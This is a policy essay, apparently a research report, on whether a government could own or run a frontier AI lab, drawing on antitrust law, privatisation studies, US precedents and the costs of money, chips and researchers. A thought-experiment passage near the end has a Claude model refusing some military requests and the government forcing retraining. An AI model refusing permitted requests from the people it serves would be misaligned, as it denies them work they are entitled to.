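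The president's approval wouldn't protect them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to support prices, even if officials had known about it and accepted it. The federal government, state governments and customers can all sue, and customers who win get three times their losses. The safety teams and audits in the White House accord probably carry little risk because they don't limit what the labs sell, but an informal agreement at the White House to delay new models would carry much more.

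The Defense Production Act already lets the government set up voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow the rules a defence against antitrust claims. Companies used such an agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits antitrust damages for joint research that companies have reported to the government, but it doesn't cover an agreement to hold back sales.

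Congress could write an antitrust exemption for AI. A narrow one would let labs share test results, report accidents and agree on safety standards, with little effect on prices. An exemption for joint pauses would need more safeguards, since the labs could use it to protect older products or keep prices high. Congress could require a regulator to approve each pause, set an end date and ban any discussion of prices or customers.

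An antitrust exemption for mergers would reduce competition the most. The labs could combine under private owners, who would have a monopolist's reasons to raise prices and delay improvements, and the public would get no shares or control in return.

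## How well governments run commercial companies

A private lab that wastes money or falls behind will lose customers and then investors, but a state-owned lab can go on this way for longer because taxpayers can cover its losses. Economists have compared state and private companies for decades, mostly in older industries such as railways, telephones, airlines and manufacturing. Private companies usually perform better, but the gap depends heavily on whether the state company has rivals and whether officials leave its managers alone.

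### Why state companies tend to be less efficient

The Hungarian economist János Kornai gave the best-known explanation of why state-owned companies can be badly run. He noticed that state factories in socialist Hungary rarely closed, however much money they lost, because the government rescued them with subsidies, tax relief or easy loans. He called this a soft budget constraint. A manager who expects a rescue has less reason to control costs, and may do better by lobbying ministers than by pleasing customers.

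Even a sensible government can fall into the habit of paying for overruns. Suppose a state lab plans a data centre that will be worth $11 billion and should cost $10 billion. After spending $6 billion, the managers report that they need another $6 billion to finish. The government would not have approved the project at $12 billion, but the first $6 billion is already spent, and another $6 billion will now buy something worth $11 billion. So the government pays, and the managers learn that they won't be penalised for estimating too low.

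Private investors make the same calculation and sometimes put more money into a bad project. But they can run out of money, and a company with many lenders struggles to renegotiate with all of them. A private lab would also have a soft budget constraint if everyone expected the US government to rescue it.

State companies also have too many goals. A private company's owners mostly want profit, while a government may also want jobs, low prices or a secure supply of a product. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001), a survey of privatisation research, points out that these goals can change with each administration, and that a government finds it easier to interfere in a company it owns. Having several goals also makes managers hard to judge. If a state lab lost $2 billion, its head could blame cheap access for schools or extra safety work, and nobody could easily prove otherwise.

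The managers of a state company may also gain little from a good idea. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled this in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), which compares a public manager with a private contractor who provides the same service. The government can't write every detail of quality into a contract, so the contractor can cut costs without asking and keep the whole saving. The contractor has to negotiate to be paid for better quality, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally.

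A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change. The government could also carry out part of the idea without that manager. If λ is the share of the gain that depends on keeping the manager, then

public manager's reward = ½ × λ × gain to society

The table applies this to three ideas at an imaginary lab, with λ at one half.

| Idea | Effect on society | Private manager's reward | Public manager's reward |
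|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same model on fewer chips | $100 million gain | $100 million | $25 million |
| Make the answers more reliable | $100 million gain | $50 million | $25 million |
| Cut safety checks | $100 million saved, $150 million of harm | $100 million | None |

Suppose each idea takes effort that the manager values at $40 million. The private manager will pursue all three ideas and the public manager none. Net of that effort, society gains $60 million from each of the first two ideas and loses $90 million from the safety cuts, so it is $30 million better off under private management. If the safety cuts did $250 million of harm, society would be $70 million worse off under private management than with a state lab that changed nothing.

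Hart, Shleifer and Vishny applied their model to prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper guards who use more violence. They concluded that the case for a government providing a service itself is strong where cutting costs does serious harm that a contract can't prevent, and weak where innovation matters or competition protects quality.

Innovation matters enormously for an AI lab, and customers who get bad answers can go elsewhere. Both features favour private ownership. But competition does nothing to protect outsiders, such as a hospital that criminals attack with the lab's model. A government could deal with that harm by regulating private labs, if it could check their safety work well enough. The harder that work is to check from outside, the stronger the case for public ownership.

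### What the statistics show

Most of the evidence comes from privatisation, because researchers can compare the same company before and after a government sells it. Megginson and Netter combine three studies covering 211 companies. Each study compares a company's average results in the three years before a public sale of shares with those in the three years after.

| Measure | Before the sale | After the sale | Companies where it rose |
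|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of sales | 8.6% | 12.6% | 68% |
| Sales per employee, after inflation (year of sale = 1) | 0.97 | 1.16 | 82% |
| Investment as a share of sales | 14% | 19% | 61% |
| Average number of employees | 22,936 | 23,222 | about half |

Higher profit can come from higher prices as well as from better management. Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes tried to separate these effects in a 1999 study of 218 privatised Mexican companies. After privatisation, the companies' profit margins rose by 24 percentage points, and their output rose by 54% even though they cut their workforces by half. La Porta and López-de-Silanes attributed 5% of the improvement in profitability to higher prices, 31% to money that had previously gone to the laid-off workers, and the remaining 64% to higher productivity.

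Customers don't always share in such gains. David Newbery and Michael Pollitt estimated that breaking up and selling Britain's state electricity generator in 1990 permanently cut costs by 5% a year compared with continued state ownership. They found that producers and their shareholders took more than the whole benefit, leaving consumers and the government worse off.

For a lab, the speed of improvement may matter more than the level of costs. Isaac Ehrlich and colleagues studied 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983 and estimated that full private ownership raised productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year. At 1.8 points a year, a private airline would be about a fifth more productive after ten years than a state airline that started at the same level. A partial sale had little effect on growth. The result didn't depend on how much competition an airline faced, which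 counts against the idea that competition alone would keep a state lab efficient.

Other evidence suggests that competition and tight budgets play a larger role in how well state-owned companies perform. In January 1990, Poland freed prices, let in foreign competitors and stopped bailing out its state factories, but kept most of them at first. Brian Pinto and colleagues found that most of the manufacturers they studied improved markedly within three years. In the United States, the government seized German and Japanese shareholdings in 17 companies during the Second World War and kept some of them for up to 23 years. Stacey Kole and Harold Mulherin could find good private comparisons for only five of the companies, but those five performed about as well as their private rivals. The government acted as a passive investor and wanted the companies to run well so that it could sell them.

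There is very little evidence on state-run work that resembles frontier research. Perhaps the most relevant study in the survey is Jonathan Karpoff's comparison of 35 government and 57 private expeditions to the Arctic between 1818 and 1909. Private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, while government ones lost more ships and lives, even after Karpoff allowed for their aims and their leaders' experience. Karpoff attributed the difference to private expeditions' better incentives and organisation. Frontier AI research is also uncertain exploration, but it needs far more money than an Arctic expedition did.

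Newer studies found more mixed results. *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* (2006), by David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy, covers nearly all the formerly state-owned manufacturers in four countries. Sales to domestic owners raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, but lowered it by 3% in Russia. Sales to foreign owners raised it by 18 to 35%. Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues note that two earlier surveys linked such uneven results to slow legal reform. A private owner who can't enforce contracts, or who can strip a company's assets without punishment, may run it no better than the state.

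China's government made its state companies more productive while keeping many of them under state control. In *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (2015), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song found that between 1998 and 2007 the state closed or sold many small companies and reorganised the large ones. The surviving state companies caught up with private ones in output per worker, but still produced much less per unit of capital. That weakness would be expensive at an AI lab, which spends heavily on chips.

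### Governments don't choose companies at random

All these comparisons have a selection problem. Governments often take over companies that are failing and sell the ones that investors want. So a state company may look worse than a private one because it was already failing when the state took it over, and a newly sold company may look good because the government sold its best company first.

Comparing a company's performance before and after privatisation only partly isolates the effect of ownership. Some companies improve before the sale, as the state railway Canadian National did between 1992 and its privatisation in 1995. The prospect of a sale may have improved its management, or the government may have waited until the railway was worth selling. Researchers also struggle to separate the effects of a sale from those of other reforms made at the same time, such as opening the market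 to competition.

Roman Frydman and colleagues tried harder than most to remove this selection bias. They compared 506 medium-sized manufacturers in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, adjusting for lasting differences between companies and differences that existed before privatisation. Privatised companies still did better, mainly by increasing revenue, but only when the new owners came from outside the company. So selection probably explains some, but not all, of the apparent advantage of private ownership.

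Selection bias could make a government look better or worse at running an AI lab than it is. If the government rescued OpenAI after investors had lost faith in the company, it would take over a weak business and might look like a bad manager. If the government seized a lab because the lab's newest model was dangerously capable, it would take over the best lab in the industry, and the previous managers would deserve most of the credit for early successes under state control.

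### Four American cases

The US government has rarely owned large commercial companies, but it has controlled or held shares in several.

| Case | Who ran daily operations | Prices | Service or products | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones, 1918–1919 | The companies' own executives | Rose | Shortages, strikes and complaints | Loss of about $13 million |
| Railways, 1917–1920 | Railway executives under a federal director | Rose | Freight moved again; fewer passenger trains | Loss of more than $1 billion |
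| General Motors, 2009–2013 | Private executives under a largely new board | Set by GM against strong rivals | Fewer brands and dealers | Loss of about $10.5 billion |
| Intel, since August 2025 | Intel's own executives | Set by Intel | Strong data-centre sales, heavy losses in contract manufacturing | Paper gain of about $15.5 billion in early November 2026 |

**Telephones.** President Woodrow Wilson took over the telephone network on 31 July 1918, officially to protect military communications. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) explains that the Post Office had nobody who could run it. On 1 August, Postmaster General Albert Burleson told all the companies' staff to keep working in the same jobs under the same bosses. By the new year, a board made up entirely of industry executives was in charge. The government promised AT&T, the largest company, its usual dividend and took on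 all the risk.

Burleson raised prices almost at once. He charged new customers $5 to $15 for a connection, then cut that to $3.50 after the war ended in November. Long-distance rates went up by 20% in January 1919, and local rates followed. Customers were furious, because they had expected lower prices from an owner that didn't need a profit. Burleson also had the good commercial idea of cutting long-distance prices by half in the evening and by three-quarters after midnight, so that the same wires could carry more traffic over the day.

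The network still lost money. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, told Congress that the losses arose simply because expenses had risen before rates did. Wages were up by about half, and the price of copper had doubled at one point. He also said Burleson hadn't interfered in AT&T's operations. A Post Office official blamed the poorer service on the thousands of telephone workers who had joined the army. Private owners would have had the same problems, so the losses are weak evidence that the Post Office managed badly.

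The takeover failed more clearly in political terms. Burleson's refusal to meet wage demands led to a large strike in New England, and his rate rises angered state regulators and customers. By June 1919 the companies, the regulators and the unions all wanted the network returned to private control, and Congress returned it at the end of July. Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation works best when the technology is stable, the risks are well understood and the network needs little new investment. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. They also note that European governments that owned both telegraphs and telephones held back the telephone to protect their telegraph revenue, which fits Arrow's argument about monopolists.

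**Railways.** Wilson had taken over the railways in December 1917, when loaded freight cars were jamming the lines to the eastern ports. The treasury secretary, William McAdoo, became their director general. Most of the federal managers he put in charge of individual railways were experienced railwaymen, often from the same company. They sent freight by whichever route was free, shared stations and repair shops, and cut competing passenger trains. By the summer of 1918 the worst congestion was over. Private companies had found this cooperation difficult, partly because each wanted to keep its own traffic and antitrust law discouraged them from pooling it.

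McAdoo raised wages substantially and freight rates by about a quarter. Costs kept rising, but his successor didn't order another general rate increase, and the Treasury covered the difference until the railways went back to their owners in March 1920. That August, federal regulators let the private companies raise freight rates by a further 25 to 40%, depending on the region. Much of the government's loss was therefore a subsidy to the railways' customers, which voters may have liked, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how well the trains ran.

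General Motors was collapsing when the US government put in $49.5 billion and took 61% of its shares in 2009. Officials had already forced out the chief executive, and they replaced much of the board. The Obama administration then said it would stay out of daily decisions, and it mostly did. GM cut its American brands from eight to four, kept setting its own car prices, and earned $4.7 billion in 2010 after losing about $31 billion in 2008. By the time the government sold its last shares in December 2013, it had recovered about $39 billion in total.

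Congress interfered with GM more than the administration did. Representative Barney Frank persuaded GM to keep a parts warehouse in his state open for another 14 months. In late 2009 Congress passed a law that let dealers appeal against closure, and GM offered to take back more than 600 of them. These concessions were small for a company of GM's size, but its board could have refused them more easily without the government as a shareholder.

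GM also shows how selection can distort judgments of state ownership. Comparing GM with Ford in 2009 would have made state ownership look disastrous, even though GM's losses came before the government took over. State ownership looks very successful if GM's results in 2008 are compared with those in 2010, but by then GM had shed most of its debts in bankruptcy and the car market was recovering. The government seems to have been a competent temporary owner that mostly left the managers alone.

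**Intel.** The chipmaker's deal is the closest in time to the AI shareholdings now under discussion. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of grants already awarded to Intel into 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it votes with the board on most matters. It can also buy another 5% of the shares at $20 each, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry, the business that makes chips. At the early November share price, that right would be worth about $8 billion. Intel's other shareholders would bear that cost if the company sold control of the foundry, which is the part of Intel the government most wants to keep in the country.

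The government pressed Intel hard for the shares. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports from court documents that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's board had found the terms unattractive but accepted them two days later. A shareholder is now suing the board and the department. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and got the grants released immediately. A judge will hear the case on 10 December.

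The US government is nominally a passive shareholder in Intel, but it has been quite active. According to Long Yue's summary of a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Trump and Lutnick pressed Apple to have Intel make some of its chips while Apple was seeking relief from a tariff. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, travels to Washington about once a month, and its finance chief briefs a Commerce Department official every quarter. The government doesn't need a board seat for any of this. Its pressure on Apple may bring Intel business, but it means Apple has to consider the government's wishes as well as the quality of Intel's chips.

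Intel's results since then have been mixed. According to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026), data-centre revenue rose 78% in the third quarter, while sales of chips for personal computers and related products fell 5%. The foundry lost $10.4 billion over the four quarters before the July report. Intel's executives say they would have had to cut investment sharply without the cash from the government, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

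Intel's share price is a poor measure of the government's influence. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculates that the public's shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November. The chip companies Arm and Marvell, in which the government had no comparable stake, also reached records in June and then fell by 60% and 55%. Changing hopes about AI therefore probably caused most of the rise and fall in Intel's price.

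In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026), a former Pentagon official, counts about 30 such deals, including Intel's. Taylor-Kale thinks government shareholdings could help secure defence supplies, but warns that the lack of clear rules invites favouritism. For an AI lab, the equivalent of the pressure on Apple would be a government official calling a large bank to suggest that it buy ChatGPT instead of Claude.

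### HealthCare.gov, GPS and software for the public

A chatbot is consumer software, and the US government's most famous failure in that field is HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. It broke down almost immediately after opening on 1 October 2013. Notes from official meetings recorded six completed enrolments on the first day.

Dozens of contractors built the parts of HealthCare.gov, and the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, tried to fit them together itself. The health department's inspector general concluded in a 2016 case study that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole project. Officials settled important rules late, which left too little time to test the complete system, and they kept the launch date despite repeated warnings.

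A small team that included engineers from Google and other technology companies then repaired the site. They set up monitoring to show everyone what was failing, met every day to decide what to fix first, and released changes continually. By 1 December the site worked for most visitors, and about 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through it by the end of the first enrolment season. The owner, the law and most of the contractors were the same as in October, but different people were making the decisions and they could act faster. This suggests that a government can run consumer software well if it lets technical managers take charge.

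GPS has been much more successful. The Air Force launched the first satellite in 1978 and declared the full system ready in 1995. Economists at RTI International estimated in 2019 that GPS had brought American businesses about $1.4 trillion in benefits. The government provides a reliable signal and publishes the technical details, and private companies compete to build the receivers, maps and apps.

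A lab can't easily copy that division of work, because an AI model is out of date within months, while the civilian GPS signal changes so slowly that old receivers keep working for many years. The military has also had trouble with GPS software. The Air Force ordered a new ground-control system in 2010 and expected it within about six years, but the Space Force, which took over the job, didn't accept delivery until 2025.

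Direct File, a free online tax-filing service that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2024, is a closer comparison for a chatbot. In its first season it was limited to simple tax returns in 12 states. About 140,000 people used it, and 90% of those who answered a survey rated it excellent or above average. The next administration dropped it before the 2026 season. A private company would rarely scrap a new product that its users liked so much unless it cost too much, but a government-run chatbot could be dropped after an election, as Direct File was.

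### What this means for a lab's daily work

GM's experience applies to a lab that has strong rivals and an owner who plans to sell. It is less useful on speed, since a car model stays on sale for years. The telephone business was more like an AI lab in its technology and its need for constant investment, but government control lasted only a year and wartime inflation distorted the results. The railways were a mature industry whose main problem was coordination, so they are a fair guide to pooling chips between labs but a poor one to inventing a better model. Intel's case shows what a minority shareholder can ask for, but not what happens under state management. HealthCare.gov is the best guide to launching software under political pressure.

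Burleson lost money because he couldn't raise prices as fast as costs rose. A state-run lab would more often be too slow to cut prices as costs fell. Suppose the cost of serving an answer halves every six months, and officials take nine months to approve a new price. A price that only covered the cost at the start would be 2^(9/6), or about 2.8, times the cost by the end. Rivals would undercut it, and the lab would lose customers while its accounts still showed a healthy margin on each sale. Officials could avoid this by approving a pricing formula instead of each price, or by letting managers set prices, as the government did at GM.

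Good customer support helps a private lab keep its customers, but for an agency on a fixed budget it only adds to costs. In the 2022 fiscal year, IRS staff answered about 13% of taxpayers' calls. After Congress gave the agency more money, it hired about 5,000 people for the phones and, by its own measure, answered 87% of calls in the next filing season. Government staff can evidently provide good support when they have the funding. A state lab could pay for support more easily if it kept its subscription income than if it had to ask Congress for money each year.

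A government-run lab could also take longer to learn what customers want. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency generally needs White House approval before it asks ten or more members of the public the same questions. Requests for simple feedback can go through a faster process, but a private lab can send out a survey the same day it writes the questions.

**Purchasing.** Federal buying rules are meant to prevent corruption and favouritism, partly by letting losing bidders object. A protest to the Government Accountability Office can hold up a contract for 100 days, and a lawsuit can take much longer. In October 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft for a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility had influenced the choice, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 without having received the service. A lab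 that waited 21 months for chips would get hardware a generation or more behind its rivals'. GM avoided these rules because it remained an ordinary company with a government shareholder, and Congress could also exempt a state lab. But without the rules, officials could more easily steer contracts to their friends.

Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job, and dismissing someone can take longer. A lab that hired this slowly could lose its preferred candidate, even without federal pay limits. When the government took over the telephones and railways, the people who ran them already worked there, so it didn't have to recruit a new workforce. It would also start with a lab's existing staff, but AI researchers can leave for a rival much more easily than a railway manager could in 1918, when the government controlled nearly every line.

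HealthCare.gov failed as a single huge launch on a fixed date and recovered through many small changes. AI labs already work through small changes, trying a new version on a few users, watching what goes wrong, and then extending or withdrawing it. An agency can do the same if a manager has the authority to approve a change the same day. If every change needs a security review, a legal review and a minister's agreement, staff will save up changes for a few big releases, which are harder to test and more embarrassing when they fail.

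A state lab would find GM's example hardest to follow on product decisions. The Obama administration could leave car designs to GM because no car threatened national security. If a government took over a lab because it feared what the next model could do, it would want to approve each release itself.

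## Whether a government could supply the money, computing and researchers

Even a state lab with excellent managers would need money, chips and researchers on the same scale as its private rivals. A government that started a new lab would have to find all three and then catch up with companies that were still improving their models. If it seized an existing lab instead, it would have all three on the first day, along with paying customers, and the difficulty would be keeping them.

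### Money

Congress approves about $200 billion a year for research, and Schneier and Sanders see frontier AI as a gap in that spending. Filling that gap would be expensive. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The company's November amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

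Those commitments run for almost two decades, so a fair comparison with a yearly budget has to spread them out:

| Period | Anthropic's commitments | Average per year | Share of a $200 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | 35% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion | 59% |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | about $30 billion | 15% |

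The figure in the last row is low only because Anthropic hasn't yet signed most of the contracts it will need by then. For the next four years, Anthropic's commitments alone equal between a third and three-fifths of all federal research spending. Roughly half of that spending goes to defence and another quarter to health, so Congress would have to find new money. It could afford to, because the government spends around $7 trillion a year and $70.7 billion is about 1% of that.

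Congress would find it harder to act quickly. Congress took about two years to get from the first version of the CHIPS Act to the 2022 law, which gave the chip industry roughly $52 billion. At the growth rate that Woodward and Rogoyski give, a two-year wait would multiply the cost of leading-edge AI by between four and 12. Private investors move faster. They put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, and Anthropic's November share sale raised $81.3 billion.

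Yearly funding would also make computing more expensive. Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on computing it had bought under short-term commitments, which Nolan reports cost it significantly more than computing under multi-year deals. A federal agency generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't voted yet, so it would tend to make the more expensive short-term commitments. Congress has avoided this problem before by letting the Pentagon sign multi-year contracts for submarines and letting the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, sell bonds.

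A seized lab would start in a far better position, because it would already have paying customers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, though lenders might withdraw the credit after a takeover.

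The danger is that the customers leave and the bills stay. If revenue fell by 30% while expenses didn't change, the operating loss would be

4 × (0.3 × $17 billion + $0.567 billion) ≈ $22.7 billion a year

where $0.567 billion is the loss that Anthropic already made in the quarter. Many of the bills really would stay. Anthropic owes its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. About 85% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to InterCapital, and a business can leave when its contract ends.

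A state lab would also have to decide how much computing to order. Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring, EconoTimes reports. He said the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the bottom tenth of the outcomes it considers possible, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. An official who expected the government to cover any shortfall would have less reason to be so careful.

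A government can finance frontier AI without having its own lab. Anthropic lists GIC and Temasek, two investment companies owned by Singapore's government, among the significant investors in its May 2026 funding round.

### Computing

The Energy Department runs the US government's largest computers, mostly for science and for simulating nuclear weapons. El Capitan in California, the world's fastest computer when it opened, draws about 30 megawatts, and Aurora, near Chicago, draws about 39. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, SpaceX's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment.

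| Machine or contract | Power |
|---|---|
| El Capitan (US government) | about 30 megawatts |
| Aurora (US government) | about 39 megawatts |
| Anthropic's lease of Colossus, an older SpaceX site | more than 300 megawatts |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | about 946 megawatts |
| Anthropic's agreements with Amazon | up to 5,000 megawatts |

The figure for the Amazon agreements comes from Anthropic's announcement of its May funding round, which GIC also published. It is the maximum future capacity, not what is running now. Power is only a rough measure of computing. AI training doesn't need the very precise arithmetic that scientific simulations do, so a megawatt of specialised AI chips does more training than a megawatt of El Capitan. The real gap is therefore probably wider than the table shows. The government couldn't simply reassign El Capitan to AI training, because the weapons laboratories need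 it.

The department plans larger machines. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia AI chips for the laboratory that houses Aurora, with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle as partners. That many chips would need roughly 150 to 200 megawatts, at most about a fifth of Colossus 2's power.

Renting would be quicker than building. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Colossus lease costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 chips. That is $15 billion a year, nearly twice the budget of the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds the Aurora supercomputer and much of American physics research. At the same price per megawatt, leasing the equivalent of Colossus 2 would cost around $47 billion a year.

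The government also builds slowly by this industry's standards. The Department of Energy announced the El Capitan contract in 2019 and got a working machine in 2024. Musk's engineers got the first part of Colossus running in 122 days in 2024, partly by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. El Capitan was harder to engineer and used a new kind of chip, but a state lab that waited five years for its computers would not catch up.

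Lockwood, an engineer with experience of government supercomputing, thinks it isn't feasible at all for the government to duplicate the AI industry. He made the argument in notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper proposing that the government own cloud computing, data and models. Lockwood points out that the Energy Department's successes have come from working with companies, which supply the machines and much of the labour. On that view, a new state lab would compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same chips and data centres. It could use priority orders under the Defense Production Act to get them sooner, but the private labs would then wait longer for theirs.

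A seized lab wouldn't have this problem at first, because its existing contracts would cover the next few years. It would still need to sign new contracts every few months, and it would need managers who know which chips to order.

### Researchers

Researchers are the cheapest of the three inputs but probably the hardest for a government to get. Federal pay is normally capped at just under $200,000 a year, while Meta has offered leading researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (Hallard, 2026), an essay by an engineer who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. Hallard thinks a researcher in the top 1% may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile.

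Matching that pay wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. Paying 500 researchers $5 million each would cost a state lab $2.5 billion a year, or 3.5% of Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months. But each researcher would earn more than 12 times the president's salary, and members of Congress would have to defend that to voters. Schneier and Sanders rule out the government matching industry pay.

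Some government laboratories can pay more than the civil service. Universities and companies run most of the Energy Department's laboratories under contract, so the staff aren't civil servants. Federal law still caps the amount of each employee's pay that a contractor can charge to the government, at about $670,000 in 2025. Pay at that level would attract many good engineers, but few of the people Meta was bidding for.

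Supporters of a public lab hope that a sense of mission would make up for lower pay. The Vanderbilt paper predicts a "more affordable mission-driven staff", an idea Lockwood calls absurd for AI. He says the government will keep losing technical staff to companies until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

The labs' own history offers stronger evidence that a mission can attract researchers. OpenAI recruited excellent researchers as a non-profit that offered them little chance of getting rich, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety when that looked like a bad financial decision. Hallard adds that many of the most important researchers are already so wealthy that another million dollars hardly matters to them. A public lab might recruit some of them if they believed in its purpose, but building weapons would put others off, however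 well the lab paid.

Citizenship rules would narrow the choice further. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a security clearance, and a top-secret one recently took around eight months on average. The think tank MacroPolo studied papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from abroad have since become citizens, so the share who couldn't get a clearance is smaller than the share who took their first degree abroad. Nobody has published that figure for the three leading labs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing gives no count of foreign staff.

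The supply of AI researchers from abroad was shrinking before anyone proposed a government takeover. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in 2025 alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* that Anthropic told investors immigration policy could hurt its recruiting.

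A government can relax these rules if it wants a project badly enough. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942. A lab that served the public with unclassified models wouldn't need security clearances for most of its staff. The rules matter most for a secret national project, which is also the kind most likely to follow a security scare. The June 2026 order, which barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of its models until the government exempted them, suggests officials don't always consider the effect on staff before they act.

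A seized lab would start with its researchers in place, but many of them stay because of what their shares are worth. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic's listing could make hundreds of employees millionaires. The company's valuation had risen from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion. Ignoring new shares issued in between, an employee with $1 million of stock at the start of that period had almost $16 million at the end. If the government took the company without paying for the shares, as Ackerman wants, employees would lose their savings and a main reason to stay. If it paid in full, they could afford to leave.

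### Hallard's argument that force breaks a lab

Hallard's essay makes the most detailed case that the government couldn't keep an existing lab at the frontier after seizing or heavily pressuring it. The essay is openly a thought experiment. It starts from the Pentagon's real dispute with Anthropic and invents what follows, to show how pressure might spread through a company. Hallard sets aside the legal questions, assuming that a determined government will find a way around them.

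A steel mill has a known recipe, in Hallard's account, and a frontier lab doesn't. Researchers make expensive guesses about training runs, sometimes succeed for reasons they can't explain, and have to work out afterwards why an ordinary run went wrong. Three feedback loops keep a successful lab ahead:

- People gather around the best models, and their requests and corrections become training data for the next ones.
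- Usage brings in revenue, which supports a high valuation and makes it easier to raise money for chips and staff.
- Most daily work at a lab is software development, so a better coding model helps the staff finish the next model sooner.

Hallard thinks the last of these matters most. The essay mentions reports that xAI staff used Claude to write software until Anthropic cut off their access, which suggests that even a rival with its own frontier model valued a few weeks' advantage in coding.

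In the scenario, the Pentagon gets access to an existing Claude model on the Pentagon's terms. The model is out of date within months, so the Pentagon asks for the newest one, which refuses some military requests. The refusals come from the model's training, so changing the contract doesn't remove them. After a legal fight, the government makes Anthropic train a version without those refusals.

Because of that order, staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and the new version takes twice as long as it should. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, starting with those who work on model safety. Managers reorganise the teams, which slows projects unrelated to the government.

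Investors then notice the departures and the open conflict, and the company's valuation falls. Anthropic struggles to raise money for the computing it has ordered. The government guarantees its debts to protect the cloud companies, and in return takes board seats and demands more classified work. Security clearances restrict which employees may talk to each other. Employees who came for the money now leave too, and customers gradually leave, so the lab gets less data from them. All three loops now weaken the lab. By the time the government controls it, the best models come from elsewhere.

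The government could replace a lab's chief executive or move its assets to a friendlier company, but it would still depend on the lab's researchers, and it can't order them to have good ideas. Chips are easy to move, and a rival's engineers would know how to use them. Model weights, data and code are easy to copy but harder to use, because many improvements work only with a particular model design. The most valuable knowledge is unwritten, including which experiments are worth running, which results to distrust and who to ask when something breaks.

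If a lab leads a rival by *L* months and a government takeover cuts its speed by a fraction *d* while the rival's speed stays the same, the lead lasts *L*/*d* months. A lab that started seven months ahead of China, the average American lead, would stay ahead for 28 months if it became a quarter slower and for 14 if it became half as fast. It would fall behind its American rivals much sooner, since American labs often lead each other by only weeks.

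### How the argument fares against the evidence

The opening of Hallard's story has already happened to Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, and investors kept funding the company. Its valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November, while senators and columnists were openly discussing public ownership. Hallard had expected a public confrontation and prominent resignations to make investors wary, and thought that even the threat of nationalisation would lower valuations across the industry.

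That counts against the claim that threats alone start the spiral. It provides little evidence about the rest, because the government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model and a court blocked the broadest ban within a month. The dispute also left employees and managers on the same side, whereas compelled retraining would have required employees to do the work they objected to.

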